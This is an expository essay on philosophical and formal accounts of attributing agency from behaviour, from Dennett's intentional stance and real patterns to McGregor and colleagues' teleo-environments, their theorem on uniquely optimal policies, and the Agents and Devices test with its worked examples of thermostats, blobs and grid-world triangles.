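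The same can happen when they interpret a person. Jones and Brown attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their predictions mostly agree but sometimes differ, even about whether she will take her own life. When they differ, each is sometimes right, and neither can find anything in his errors that would help him improve. Dennett holds that in such a case there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, and that the choice between the two patterns "would indeed be up to the observer".

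Dennett thinks some interpretations are simply wrong, such as one on which Ella didn't know the gun was loaded because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. In *True Believers* he also thought that radically different but equally good interpretations of human beings would hardly ever arise in practice. He borrowed a comparison with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. Although Jones and Brown disagree about what Ella believes, both predict what she will do by attributing beliefs to her, so their disagreement gives no reason to doubt that she is an agent.

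### Mild realism and its critics

Dennett calls his position "mild realism". He compares a belief to a centre of gravity, a point that nobody could find by cutting an object open but that physicists use because it sums up real forces. He contrasts this with his "lost sock center", a point defined by the positions of all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He places his view between that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain, and that of Richard Rorty, who held, as Dennett describes him, that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Against Rorty, Dennett points out that astrologers also claim to see patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

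This leaves open what produces a pattern. Dennett printed a second set of images by a different process. He scattered dots thickly around five evenly spaced positions, then repeatedly sharpened the contrast until something like bar code appeared. No step was "ten black, ten white". He held that it can be rational to ignore the difference and describe both sets as bar code. Someone who thinks agency requires a particular mechanism will reply that the difference he ignores is the one that matters. Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents* (2022), object that a compression test is based only on what a system actually does, so it might count a rock that happens to block water as an agent. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

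McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, doubts that anyone can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Oceanographers find a bulge of about twenty kilometres at the equator in a set of sea-level measurements, and they attribute it to the earth's rotation. In the same measurements, they find that the sea stands some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, which they attribute to the uneven distribution of mass in the earth. Mathematically, any data set is the sum of whatever pattern you choose and a remainder. McAllister concludes that if one pattern corresponds to a structure in the world, all of them do.

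Dennett's criterion still excludes many patterns. Most patterns of 900 dots take about 900 bits to describe, so the pattern and its remainder together are longer than the bit map. But McAllister wants to know which patterns have causes in the world, and a shorter description doesn't show this. Some critics invent perverse examples of patterns. Andersen (2024) replies in *Pattern Ontologies At Work* that a bare definition should not be expected to rule them out.

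Tyler Millhouse, a philosopher, proposed a stricter test in *Really Real Patterns* (2021). He measures how much work it takes to interpret a system as having the pattern by the length of the program that would carry out the interpretation. The more complex the interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The Santa Fe Institute, where he was then a researcher, illustrates the danger of seeing a pattern that isn't there with a scan of a dead salmon. Researchers scanned the fish as a warning to their colleagues, and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's point of view.

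The temperature of a stone on a beach varies slightly from minute to minute. With a table that assigns a chess move to each reading, anyone could find a grandmaster's game in the stone. But the table would have to contain the whole game, and it would not help with the next game. The computer in the Game of Life needs only a short key, because the same stream of gliders stands for the same move every time. By Millhouse's test, therefore, the computer is playing chess and the stone is not. A thermostat also passes, since "too cold" can stand for one state of its sensor and "heat" for one state of its switch. The test excludes patterns that the interpreter has supplied, but it doesn't settle whether a pattern as small as the thermostat's is enough for agency.

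### Frames of reference

Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on a frame of reference, a set of choices that an observer must make first. One choice is where to draw the system's boundary. For a person feeling her way with a stick, the boundary might include the stick or stop at her hand. The observer must also choose which variables to use to describe causes and effects, because a system can appear to be the source of its action under one choice and not under another.

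An observer must also decide which goals to attribute to a system, because its behaviour alone is consistent with too many. A goal that assigns zero value to every outcome is consistent with anything a system does, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. The observer needs some principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to dismiss such goals as meaningless. Another choice is what counts as adapting. A thermostat changes its output when the signal changes, but its two rules never change, so it adapts if adapting means changing outputs, but not if it means changing rules. Abel and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary".

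In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Brett Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". Their own criterion concerns how a system processes information internally.

The objection counts against the claim that agency is arbitrary, but not against the claim that it depends on a frame of reference. Whether a mountain is visible depends on where the viewer stands, but once that place is specified, the answer is a fact about the mountain and the land around it, whatever the viewer thinks. Abel and colleagues show at most that agency depends on a frame in this way. The choice of frame would be arbitrary only if there were no good reason to prefer one frame to another. They leave open how to choose, but suggest that Dennett's stance could become a rule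 for choosing the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. That rule would exclude a frame in which rocks try to convince us that they are rocks, because nobody can predict anything new with it.

Kagan and colleagues may still have a reason to want a definition that doesn't depend on the observer's abilities. They worry that careless talk of agents leads people to assign moral responsibility or moral standing to the wrong things. If these depended on how well the observer could calculate, the Martians' calculating ability would affect what they owed us. *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Orseau, McGregor and Legg, makes the classification depend on the observer's prior knowledge and on how efficiently she can apply each kind of explanation. Dennett's 1991 definition avoids this, because whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on how clever the observer is. But the observer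 still chooses which facts to describe.

Gładziejewski makes much the same distinction. He argues that our goals and limits determine which patterns we use, but not whether a given description compresses the data. He is a realist about patterns in the signals that reach our senses, and he allows that we may project some of what we perceive onto the world. Perceiving a baby's position, for example, is closer to plain description than perceiving its cuteness, which depends more on our own reactions. Compression alone doesn't settle whether agency is more like the position or the cuteness.

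In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) treats calling something an agent as a form of compression, which researchers choose for its predictive power in their field. His example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. Control theorists see a network of feedback loops with a minimal kind of agency. Developmental biologists see goal-directed behaviour spread across many parts of the organism. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that it is an agent, because it has no working memory or representation of its goal. Computer scientists see an optimisation process without true agency.

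Hallgren concludes that these models reflect what researchers in each field want to predict, not inherent properties of the mould. But by his own account, the models make different predictions. The feedback model implies that the mould won't learn from one trial to the next, while the biologists' model predicts flexible responses to new kinds of disturbance. If a mould did reliably better in its tenth maze than in its first, and nothing else had changed, the control theorists would have to revise their model, however well it suited their purposes.

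## How does McGregor model agency from outside?

Control theorists and developmental biologists can agree on what a slime mould has done and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Simon McGregor, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, starts from the behaviour and asks when an observer can consistently treat a system as if it were pursuing a goal. He leaves open whether true agency requires anything more.

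McGregor introduced this idea of as-if agency in papers from 2016 and 2017. Under the 2017 definition, which McGregor and colleagues quote in their later work, a system is an as-if agent relative to a formal theory of rationality and a set of "cognitive parameters" if its effects on its surroundings are roughly rational decisions. A thermostat that heats a cold room could qualify relative to parameters on which the room is cold and warmth is good, but not relative to parameters on which warmth is bad. In 2017 McGregor suggested using utility theory, which ranks actions by how good their results are on average. His later papers use a simpler theory, on which a rational agent maximises its chance of reaching a single goal.

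### Reasons to start from behaviour

McGregor's theory concerns only the sense in which thermostats behave as though they were agents, so he doesn't need to convince a sceptic that they are. He and his colleagues ask the reader to picture a robot that someone else built, for a purpose the observer may not know. Suppose it crosses a room and stops at an apple. One observer might describe gears and control systems whose states produce each movement. Another might describe a goal, the apple, and surroundings in which exactly these movements are the best way to reach it. McGregor and his colleagues stress that these are two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, not rival hypotheses. Finding gears inside the robot is therefore not evidence against the description in terms of a goal. Dretske could accept that both descriptions fit and still ask which of them explains the movement.

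### Predicting the middle from the end

McGregor and Chrisley (2020) argue in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology* that someone with no instinct for seeing goals and beliefs in things would still have reason to invent both ideas. The argument is meant to hold even if people see goals and beliefs only because evolution equipped them to deal with other people.

McGregor imagines an "ultra-scientist" who can reason about physical behaviour but has no notion of a mind. To show what she lacks, McGregor uses a test that psychologists give to children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a different box. The psychologist asks where Sally will look for it, and young children tend to point, wrongly, to where the marble is now. The ultra-scientist can't answer the question because she doesn't understand "look for". If someone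 asks her instead which box the Sally object will move towards, she answers that she hasn't observed the object often enough to predict.

The ultra-scientist then receives a strange blob, one centimetre across, and an apparatus for testing it. In each trial, a ball-bearing rolls down a rugged slope and drops through one of two chutes, ten centimetres apart, within five seconds. The blob always starts at the same spot on the floor, where a line separates the two chutes. After each trial she learns which chute the ball came through and when, the blob's top speed, and where the blob ended up. She finds that the blob never exceeds a certain speed, and that in over 90% of trials it is directly under the ball's chute within five seconds.

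In a new trial, she wants to predict which side of the line the blob will be on after three seconds. She knows which chute to expect the ball from, because certain angles and speeds of release reliably send it to the left and others to the right. Suppose the ball will come out on the left, the left-hand chute is 5 cm from the line, and the blob's top speed is 2 cm per second. The blob will probably be under the chute at five seconds. It can cover at most 4 cm in the last two seconds, so at three seconds it must already be within 4 cm of the chute, which puts it to the left of the line.

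McGregor and Chrisley call this temporal interpolation. The prediction relies on a later event, but that event doesn't cause the earlier one. The scientist knows from past trials how things tend to end and how fast the blob can move, and she uses both to predict what happens in between.

In an appendix they work out how far she can trust such a prediction. Suppose that there are 100 trials, half of them with left-hand releases, that 99% of balls fall as expected, and that the blob ends up under the ball's chute 90% of the time. After a left-hand release, the blob can go right only if it misses the ball or the ball falls the wrong way. The blob misses in 10 trials and the ball falls the wrong way in 1. Even if all of these failures follow left-hand releases, the blob still goes left in at least 39 of the 50, or 78%. She can reach this figure without knowing how the blob works.

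In principle, she could leave out where the ball ends up and list every release setting after which the blob goes left. But the slope is so rugged that the list would have no visible pattern, whereas "the blob ends up where the ball does" is one short sentence. If balls released to the left always fell on the left, she would not need to mention where the ball ends up. The argument for attributing a goal therefore depends on the outcome being easier to describe than the release settings that lead to it, and this may vary with the observer.

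### Why a goal is not enough

At this stage the scientist can attribute something like a goal to the blob, but nothing like a belief. The ball may simply attract the blob, as a magnet would. An observer who reasoned only from how things usually end up would also fail the Sally–Anne test. Knowing that Sally usually ends up with her marble in her hand, the observer would predict that Sally will go to the box where the marble is now.

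McGregor and Chrisley then add that the slope is inside a lead-lined box that hangs from cables in a vacuum, and that the front of the box closes soon after the ball is released. In one trial, the scientist waits for the box to close and then switches on a magnetic field inside it, which diverts the ball from the left-hand chute to the right-hand one. If she reasoned from the usual ending, she would now expect the blob on the right.

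However, she believes that no influence can cross space without something to carry it, and very little could get out of that box. The blob's motion depends on its own internal state and on whatever reaches its surface. If the field has changed neither by the three-second mark, the blob must move as it would have without the field, so she should expect it on the left.

Her best prediction therefore refers to an imagined trial with no magnetic field. The blob does what would have brought it under the ball in that trial, even though this leads it away from the ball in the actual trial. McGregor and Chrisley treat the imagined trial as the counterpart of a belief and the usual ending as the counterpart of a goal. This gives the familiar principle that an agent will do what would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. The beliefs must be fallible because the world can change before any effect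 of the change reaches the system. Someone who explained the blob's behavior by its goal alone would have to suppose that the field affected its movements without anything carrying the effect to the blob.

The two authors also use this argument to criticise Dennett. They consider his account circular because he defines the intentional stance in terms of belief, and then defines a believer as something the stance predicts well. Their own description of the blob, by contrast, mentions only positions, speeds and barriers. They also think that Dennett's Martians are too limited. A Martian who could only calculate forward from the present would be just as baffled by a human who glances at a rugged slope, sees nothing on it that could stop a rolling rock, and predicts that the rock will cross a line halfway down. The human simply knows where rocks end up. On this view, the Martian's surprise that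 anyone could predict a car's arrival from one telephone call is weaker evidence about beliefs than Dennett supposed.

McGregor and Chrisley's conditions are easy to meet, though. A letter usually reaches the person named on the envelope. If she moves after the sender posts it and the post office doesn't find out, the letter goes to her old address, which would be the right place if she still lived there. Someone who couldn't read the envelope but knew where she used to live could predict the letter's route in the way the ultra-scientist predicts the blob's. Few people would credit the letter with a false belief, and the obvious false belief is the sender's. McGregor and Chrisley could accept this. They claim only that states resembling beliefs and goals are sometimes the best tools for prediction, and they deliberately don't say what this implies about beliefs or goals in the system itself.

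### A system as a transducer

In two papers from 2025, McGregor, timorl and Nathaniel Virgo put as-if agency into a mathematical form. They keep nothing of the system except its inputs and outputs. Time passes in steps, and the sets of possible inputs and outputs are both finite. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, define a transducer as a pair:

π = (P, T)

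P gives the probability of each possible next output. T takes the system's input and output at the current step and gives a new transducer, which describes the system from the next step onwards. The output comes before the input at each step, so it can depend only on inputs from earlier steps. A policy is a transducer whose inputs are sensor signals (the set S) and whose outputs are actions (the set A).

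This definition relies on coinduction, a method for defining and reasoning about objects with an infinite structure. Coinduction allows the definition to explain transducers in terms of further transducers without ever reaching a simplest case, which would otherwise look circular. In practice, you have described a transducer completely if you can say, at every point, what it may do next and what it then becomes.

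Two transducers, which turn into each other, are enough to describe the thermostat set to 20 °C. H (for "heating") describes it just after a "too cold" signal, and R (for "resting") just after an "OK" signal.

- H gives "on" with probability 1. It stays H after "too cold" and becomes R after "OK".
- R gives "off" with probability 1. It becomes H after "too cold" and stays R after "OK".

The thermostat with a stuck contact is a single transducer, K, which always outputs "on" and remains K whatever the signal. These descriptions leave out whether a thermostat uses a metal strip or a chip, so two thermostats that follow the same two rules are the same transducer even if one uses a strip and the other a chip.

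### Attributing a goal and a world together

To attribute beliefs and a goal, the theorist imagines a world for the system to act in. This world, called a teleo-environment and written ε, is a transducer from A to S × {⊥, ⊤}, the opposite direction to the system. At each step it takes in the system's action and gives out a sensor signal and a mark showing whether success has occurred on that step (⊤) or not (⊥). The system receives only the signal, so it may not know whether it has succeeded. Its attributed goal is for success to occur at least once, and later successes make no difference.

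Write Success(π, ε) for the probability that policy π achieves at least one success in ε. The policy is optimal for ε if no other policy π′ does better:

Success(π, ε) ≥ Success(π′, ε) for every policy π′

When this holds, McGregor and colleagues call ε a permissible attribution for π. This means we can suppose without inconsistency that the system is perfectly rational, believes it is in the world ε describes, and wants success there.

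A teleo-environment for a thermostat is simple to build, though McGregor and coauthors don't work through one. Suppose a visitor will enter a house once, at an unpredictable time. Doors open and close, so every minute the sensor is equally likely to signal "too cold" or "OK". Each minute until the visitor comes, the chance that she arrives is 1 in 10. The thermostat succeeds if she finds the heating on after a "too cold" signal or off after an "OK" signal. After her visit, it can no longer succeed.

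Suppose the thermostat has just sensed "too cold", so that its policy is H. Whenever the visitor comes, the heating will be as she wants it, so the probability of success is 1 and no policy can beat that. The stuck thermostat K succeeds if she comes in the first minute, and otherwise succeeds half the time:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

This teleo-environment is therefore a permissible attribution for the working thermostat but not for the stuck one. If the imagined visitor wanted the heating on regardless of the signal, it would be permissible for the stuck thermostat but not for the working one. The example needs a visitor because of the "at least once" rule. If success meant only that the room reached 20 °C at some point, the stuck thermostat might do as well as the working one, since it never stops heating.

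The imagined house includes the belief that only the latest signal matters. The attribution is permissible even if that belief is false, as when the owner of the real house lives alone and nobody ever visits, because a teleo-environment represents the world as the system supposedly takes it to be. The mathematics also contains nothing about heat, so the same description would fit a device that fills a water tank, as with Dennett's plain thermostat.

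Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, usually taking its environment as known. McGregor and colleagues let the environment vary along with the goal, so they find many more ways to interpret the same behaviour. They also contrast their approach with work on the free energy principle, a theory with roots in neuroscience, whose proponents tend to look for one privileged state of belief in each system. McGregor and colleagues consider having many interpretations a strength, because an observer who adopts the intentional stance can then also choose how to apply it. In related work, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) uses interpretation maps, which assign beliefs to a system's internal states.

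### Updating on success that hasn't happened

An attribution made now may not suit the system a minute later, when it has acted, sensed something and become a different transducer. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always carry a permissible attribution forward with a version of Bayes' rule. She updates the attributed belief on what the system did, on what it sensed and on success not having occurred at that step. They call this value-laden filtering, where "filtering" is the standard term for updating beliefs about something that changes over time. In symbols, with the dot meaning "as it will be after":

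if π is optimal for ε, then π • (s, a) is optimal for ε • (a, (s, ⊥))

It is odd to update on ⊥, since the system can't sense it and success may in fact have occurred. The reason becomes clear when we split up the probability of success:

chance of at least one success = chance of success now + chance of none now × chance of success later, given none now

The system's later actions affect only the last term, which concerns worlds where success hasn't yet happened. If success has already happened, nothing the system does can improve the result.

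The proof uses this fact. If some other policy did better than the system's own from the next step on, in the worlds where success hadn't yet occurred, the system could have raised its overall chance of success by following its own policy for one step and then switching. Its own policy would therefore not have been optimal.

The paper illustrates the effect with a system that has already taken one step. With probability 0.9 it has succeeded and is in environment X. Otherwise it hasn't succeeded and is in environment Y. Its sensor readings don't distinguish X from Y. Action A brings success only in X, and action B only in Y.

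| Action | Chance of success from now on | Chance of at least one success overall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |

If the system always chooses A, it fails in Y and succeeds again in X, where a second success adds nothing. Its chance of at least one success therefore stays at 0.9. If it chooses B, it has either succeeded already or succeeds now, so its chance is 1. An observer who updated the attributed belief only on what the system sensed would give X a probability of 0.9 and expect A. If she also updates on success not having occurred, the probability of X drops to 0, because the system enters X only by succeeding. That leaves only Y, so she correctly expects B.

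People reason like this too. Suppose you left a message for a friend at her office, and there is a 90% chance that she heard it and went home. You have time for one more call. You should ring the office, even though she is probably at home, because the call matters only if she missed the message.

The companion paper contains a case in which the ordinary update makes an optimal system look irrational. Every step brings success with probability 3/4 until the system makes a mistake, after which success is impossible. Before the first success the correct action is 0, and afterwards it is 1. A system that always does 0 is optimal, since it is certain to succeed eventually. After one step, an observer who ignores the success mark gives a probability of 3/4 to the world having switched to 1. In the world as she now describes it, a policy that does the wrong thing still has one 3/4 chance before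 its mistake takes effect:

- always 0: 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 13/16
- always 1: 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1 = 15/16

She would have to conclude that the system had stopped being rational, though its policy hasn't changed. If she also updates on ⊥, the world hasn't switched, and 0 is still the best action.

An observer who prefers ordinary updating can choose a different attribution from the start. McGregor and colleagues show how to alter any teleo-environment so that success can occur only once, without changing any policy's chance of achieving it. The thermostat's visitor, who comes only once, is an example. After this change, action A no longer achieves anything in X. The observer can leave the attributed belief that the system is in X at 0.9 and still expect the system to choose B, because B has a 0.1 chance of success and A has none. The choice of B is therefore consistent with an attributed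 belief in X of either 0.9 or 0. McGregor and colleagues accept that a system's attributed beliefs are not unique.

Carrying an attribution forward can fail when the system's abilities are limited. In an adapted version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to turn off at the second one but can't remember whether he has passed any. If he turns at each exit with probability p, he gets it right with probability (1 − p) × p, which is highest when p is 1/2. His best strategy is therefore to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

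After he passes the first exit, his updated problem is to turn at the next one. He still turns with probability 1/2, although a memoryless driver who turned 99% of the time would now do better. So the observer can attribute the goal and beliefs to him at the start, but can't update them by value-laden filtering. McGregor and colleagues prove that such updating works for any limited class of policies whose members can switch, after a particular history, to what another member would have done from there. The driver can't make that switch because he has no memory.

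### What the model leaves out

In McGregor and colleagues' model, a theorist who already has a system's whole policy wants to know which beliefs and goals are consistent with it. Dennett's chess player, by contrast, attributes beliefs to the computer because she doesn't know what it will do. McGregor and colleagues do not assert the predictive criterion. They never claim that a system with a permissible attribution is an agent, and their model does not measure how useful an attribution is for prediction.

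McGregor and colleagues' model doesn't capture the idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others, which they call a "crucial missing component" of their work. The model identifies the permissible attributions but doesn't rank them. For instance, attributing a world in which success is impossible is permissible for every policy, because all policies do equally badly there. They can also attribute to any deterministic system the belief that it will lose all chance of success unless it acts exactly as it does. They suspect that such a belief would rarely if ever help to explain a real agent. Dennett could dismiss the lectern's supposed beliefs because they yield no new predictions, but McGregor and colleagues have no equivalent test yet. They suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory or computing power,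 which they have only begun to explore.

The model also lacks any account of how a system represents its beliefs or reasons with them. In the paper's example, a person believes that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the number of biscuits squared is 49, although both are true in exactly the same circumstances. A teleo-environment can't distinguish the two beliefs, because it only describes how the world might be and what would follow from each action.

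In *Embodied Sensorimotor (Hyper)intensionality*, McGregor (2025) develops the problem with an example about distances. Suppose he is 90% sure that Athens is less than 1,900 km from Berlin and 80% sure that Berlin is less than 500 km from Copenhagen. He also knows that the direct distance from Athens to Copenhagen can't be longer than the route through Berlin. He might still be unsure for a moment whether Athens is less than 2,500 km from Copenhagen. If his beliefs were consistent probabilities about the world, he would have to be at least 70% sure, because the distance can reach 2,500 km only if at least one of his two estimates is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 10% + 20% = 30%. McGregor gives this limit as 15%, which is too low, but his argument doesn't depend on the figure.

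McGregor concludes that theories which treat the brain as calculating with probabilities face a dilemma. If the probabilities apply to states of the world, it is clear how beliefs should guide action. For example, a pilot in Athens with fuel for 2,500 km can reach Copenhagen if it is close enough. But such a theory cannot represent a pilot who hasn't yet worked out what follows from her beliefs. If the probabilities apply to sentences instead, a person can believe one sentence and not another that follows from it, but it is much harder to say what she should do.

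The model of teleo-environments has the first of these problems, and McGregor and colleagues expect that explaining patterns of delay and error would require much more mathematics. In Stich's example, a boy at a lemonade stand gets the change wrong because he is bad at sums. An observer could find a teleo-environment in which a quarter is worth 23 cents, or one in which success means cheating the customer, but Stich rejected both explanations. The observer could also exclude correct subtraction from the class of policies, but still could not describe the step at which the boy went wrong.

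## Can behaviour alone separate agents from other systems?

Under a simple behavioural test, a system would count as an agent if its policy were the best way to pursue some goal, given some beliefs about the world. Every system would pass, because we could always attribute to it the belief that success is impossible, and given that belief no policy is better than any other.

A stricter test would require a teleo-environment in which the system's policy is the only optimal one, so that the attributed goal and beliefs settle everything the system does. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance. The test therefore excludes some policies, but not the ones a test for agency should. A lectern that stays put whatever happens passes, while a mouse that heads for the cheese but occasionally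 takes a random turn fails.

### Why deterministic policies pass

McGregor and his co-authors prove that every deterministic policy passes by building a world around it. Signals in this world are random. Each step brings success with probability 3/4 as long as the system has done exactly what the policy prescribes, but any other action makes success permanently impossible. A system that follows the policy is therefore certain to succeed eventually, while any other system has some chance of departing from it before its first success and so never succeeding.

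Take the thermostat that heats after a "too cold" signal and rests after an "OK" signal, and suppose it has just sensed "too cold". In the world built around its policy, it succeeds with probability 1. The thermostat with a stuck contact, which always heats, does slightly worse. Call its chance of success x. In the first minute it behaves correctly and succeeds with probability 3/4. If it doesn't succeed, half the time the next signal is "too cold" and it is back where it started. The other half of the time the signal is "OK", and it wrongly goes on heating. It still has a 3/4 chance in that minute, because the world reacts to a wrong action only from the next step, but it has no chance afterwards:

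x = 3/4 + 1/4 × (1/2 × x + 1/2 × 3/4)

This gives x = 27/28, or about 0.96, so the working thermostat's policy is better. But the stuck thermostat's policy is also deterministic, and in the world built around it, the working thermostat does worse than the stuck one.

The other half of the proof shows that a policy involving chance can never be uniquely optimal. Suppose a thermostat tosses a coin in the first minute to decide whether to heat, and follows its two rules from then on. In any world, its chance of success is the average of the chances of two otherwise identical thermostats, one that heats in the first minute and one that doesn't. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so at least one of those two thermostats does at least as well.

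A world singles out one policy only if the system can never be certain that it has already succeeded and every signal remains possible. Once the system was certain of success, its actions would make no difference, so other policies would do just as well. A policy's response to an impossible signal makes no difference either. A world with the imagined visitor, who comes at an unpredictable time and wants the heating to match the latest signal, meets both conditions. It also singles out the working thermostat's policy, because a thermostat that departs from the two rules might do so in the minute she arrives. A goal that makes some sense to us can therefore pick out the same behaviour as a goal that merely repeats the policy.

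McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour, though they don't find it mathematically surprising. It refutes tests that require only that a suitable goal exists, but not tests that also consider how good the goal is as an explanation. The world in the proof contains the whole policy, so an observer can't describe that world until she knows everything the thermostat would do. Dennett dismissed the lectern's supposed desire for the same reason.

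The theorem is strong because it concerns whole policies. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* points out that bad luck can hide a poker player's skill in a record of results. But the theorem shows that even complete knowledge of a system's policy isn't enough to tell whether it is an agent.

### What a memory limit changes

The argument about chance compares a policy with every other policy, including those that need a better memory. The absent-minded driver, who wants to take the second exit, shows what happens if we restrict the comparison to drivers without memory. His best strategy is to toss a coin at every exit, and no other probability p of continuing does as well, because his chance of success is

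p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore uniquely optimal within this group, even though it involves chance. The averaging argument fails because the coin-tosser's chance of success is not an average of the chances that fixed habits give. A driver who always continues never succeeds, and neither does one who always exits, so choosing between these habits with a single toss at the start would never succeed either. The coin-tosser has a 1/4 chance because he sometimes does different things at different exits, and a driver would need a memory to do that by design.

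A memory limit can also make the best available behaviour look like a mistake. McGregor and colleagues describe a task in which a system must start with a special action and then copy each signal it receives. Suppose there are ten signals and the system has ten memory states, each tied to one action. It needs one state for the opening action, so it can copy only nine of the signals. Its policy is uniquely optimal among systems with ten states, but a system with eleven would do better.

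An observer watches a driver who decides at random, with even odds, whether to leave at each exit. If she compares this behaviour with every possible policy, no goal singles it out. The goal of taking the second exit does single it out if she knows that the driver has no memory, because she can then limit the comparison to policies that need none. But she can't learn from the behaviour that the driver has no memory, since a driver who had one and ignored it would behave the same way.

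### Agents against devices

Seven years before the theorem, McGregor helped design a test of the kind it challenges. In *Agents and Devices*, he, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg ask whether descriptions in terms of goals predict a system's behaviour better than direct descriptions of how the system responds to its inputs, rather than whether a goal fits the behaviour. They call a system described by its responses to inputs a device.

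They compare two large collections of models, which they call mixtures. One mixture contains devices, each with a weight that represents how plausible it is beforehand. The other contains agents, each with a goal and a tendency to make the moves that serve it best. Each mixture gives a probability to the actions the system actually took, given its inputs. Write M_d for the probability from the devices and M_g for the probability from the goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

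P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

In a test of this, a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on whether a wall, an empty cell or a balloon of a particular colour is in front of it. That makes 24 situations, and about 280 trillion rules that assign a move to each. The device mixture learns the rule as the triangle moves. In a new situation it gives each move a probability of 1/4, and after k identical moves in the same situation it gives that move a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 4).

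A triangle that goes round a small square meets four situations in turn. Over six rounds, the mixture gives the six identical moves in each situation a combined probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9, which is 1/84. It gives all 24 moves together a probability of about 1 in 50 million, which is far higher than the 1 in 280 trillion chance of guessing every move correctly at random.

The goal mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon, with equal weights. For each goal, the program calculates the best moves from every cell. At each step, it assigns a total probability of 1 − ε to the best moves and ε to the others. It then averages the probability of the whole journey over all values of ε between 0 and 1. If the triangle takes 20 steps, each the only best move towards the red balloon, its journey has a probability of 1/21 under the goal of reaching that balloon.

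Each result is a negative log-likelihood, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigned to the record. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring mixture by about 2.7.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | about 110 billion to 1 for a device |
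| Heading straight for a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for a device |

The odds in the table follow from the scores. For the wall-follower, the paper also gives a posterior that implies odds of only about 30 million to 1. That doesn't match the wall-follower's scores, but both figures support the same conclusion.

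Most of these verdicts agree with what people would probably say. However, the odds measure how much evidence the record contains, not how much of an agent the system is. The triangle that wandered to its balloon got higher odds than the one that went straight there, partly because it took more steps and so gave more evidence. For the random triangle, guessing each move with probability 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either mixture, so the odds of 12 to 1 mean only that the device mixture predicted its moves less badly than the other mixture did.

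### When the verdict reverses

In another run, the triangle seems to head for one balloon and then changes course for the green one. The device mixture scores 64.49. The goal mixture, in which an agent keeps the same goal throughout, scores 92.14, so the odds are about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. A second version of the goal mixture lets agents change goals. At step t, an agent keeps its goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise may take up another. This version scores 30.30, so the odds become about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent.

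The triangle's journey and the device mixture are the same in both calculations, and only the assumption about what agents are like has changed. The new assumption seems reasonable, since people do switch goals, and the model's extra flexibility is offset by slightly worse predictions of steady behaviour. But an observer who hadn't thought of goal switching would have been almost certain of the wrong answer, because even odds of a trillion to 1 only compare the models that the observer has considered.

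The verdict on the wall-follower has the same weakness. The paper acknowledges that one may be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. None of the four goals in the test involves walls, so the test never compared that description with the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn". To apply the method outside a toy world, an observer would need a much longer list of goals, or a way to search for them.

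With a longer list, though, the problem from the theorem returns, because a list of every possible goal includes one that rewards exactly the moves the triangle made. The general theory therefore gives each goal or device a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length in bits of its shortest description, so longer descriptions count for less. Trivial goals, which every move serves equally well, do little harm because they predict each of the four moves with probability 1/4, which is no better than guessing.

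This weighting causes a problem because a device description can copy any agent description. It only has to include a program that takes any goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. This adds a fixed length to the description, however long the record becomes. One proposed remedy is to penalise devices for the time their calculations take as well. But agents' planning time is not penalised, so now everything may look like an agent. To compensate, the proposal also squares the weights of goals, so that a goal of 10 bits gets a weight of about one in a million instead of one in a thousand.

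They give no derivation of this correction, and it penalises a sensible but complicated goal as much as a contrived one. This may not matter in clear cases. A thermostat, however, is on what they call a "knife edge", because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. The choice of penalty could therefore decide whether the thermostat counts as an agent. That choice would matter less for the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

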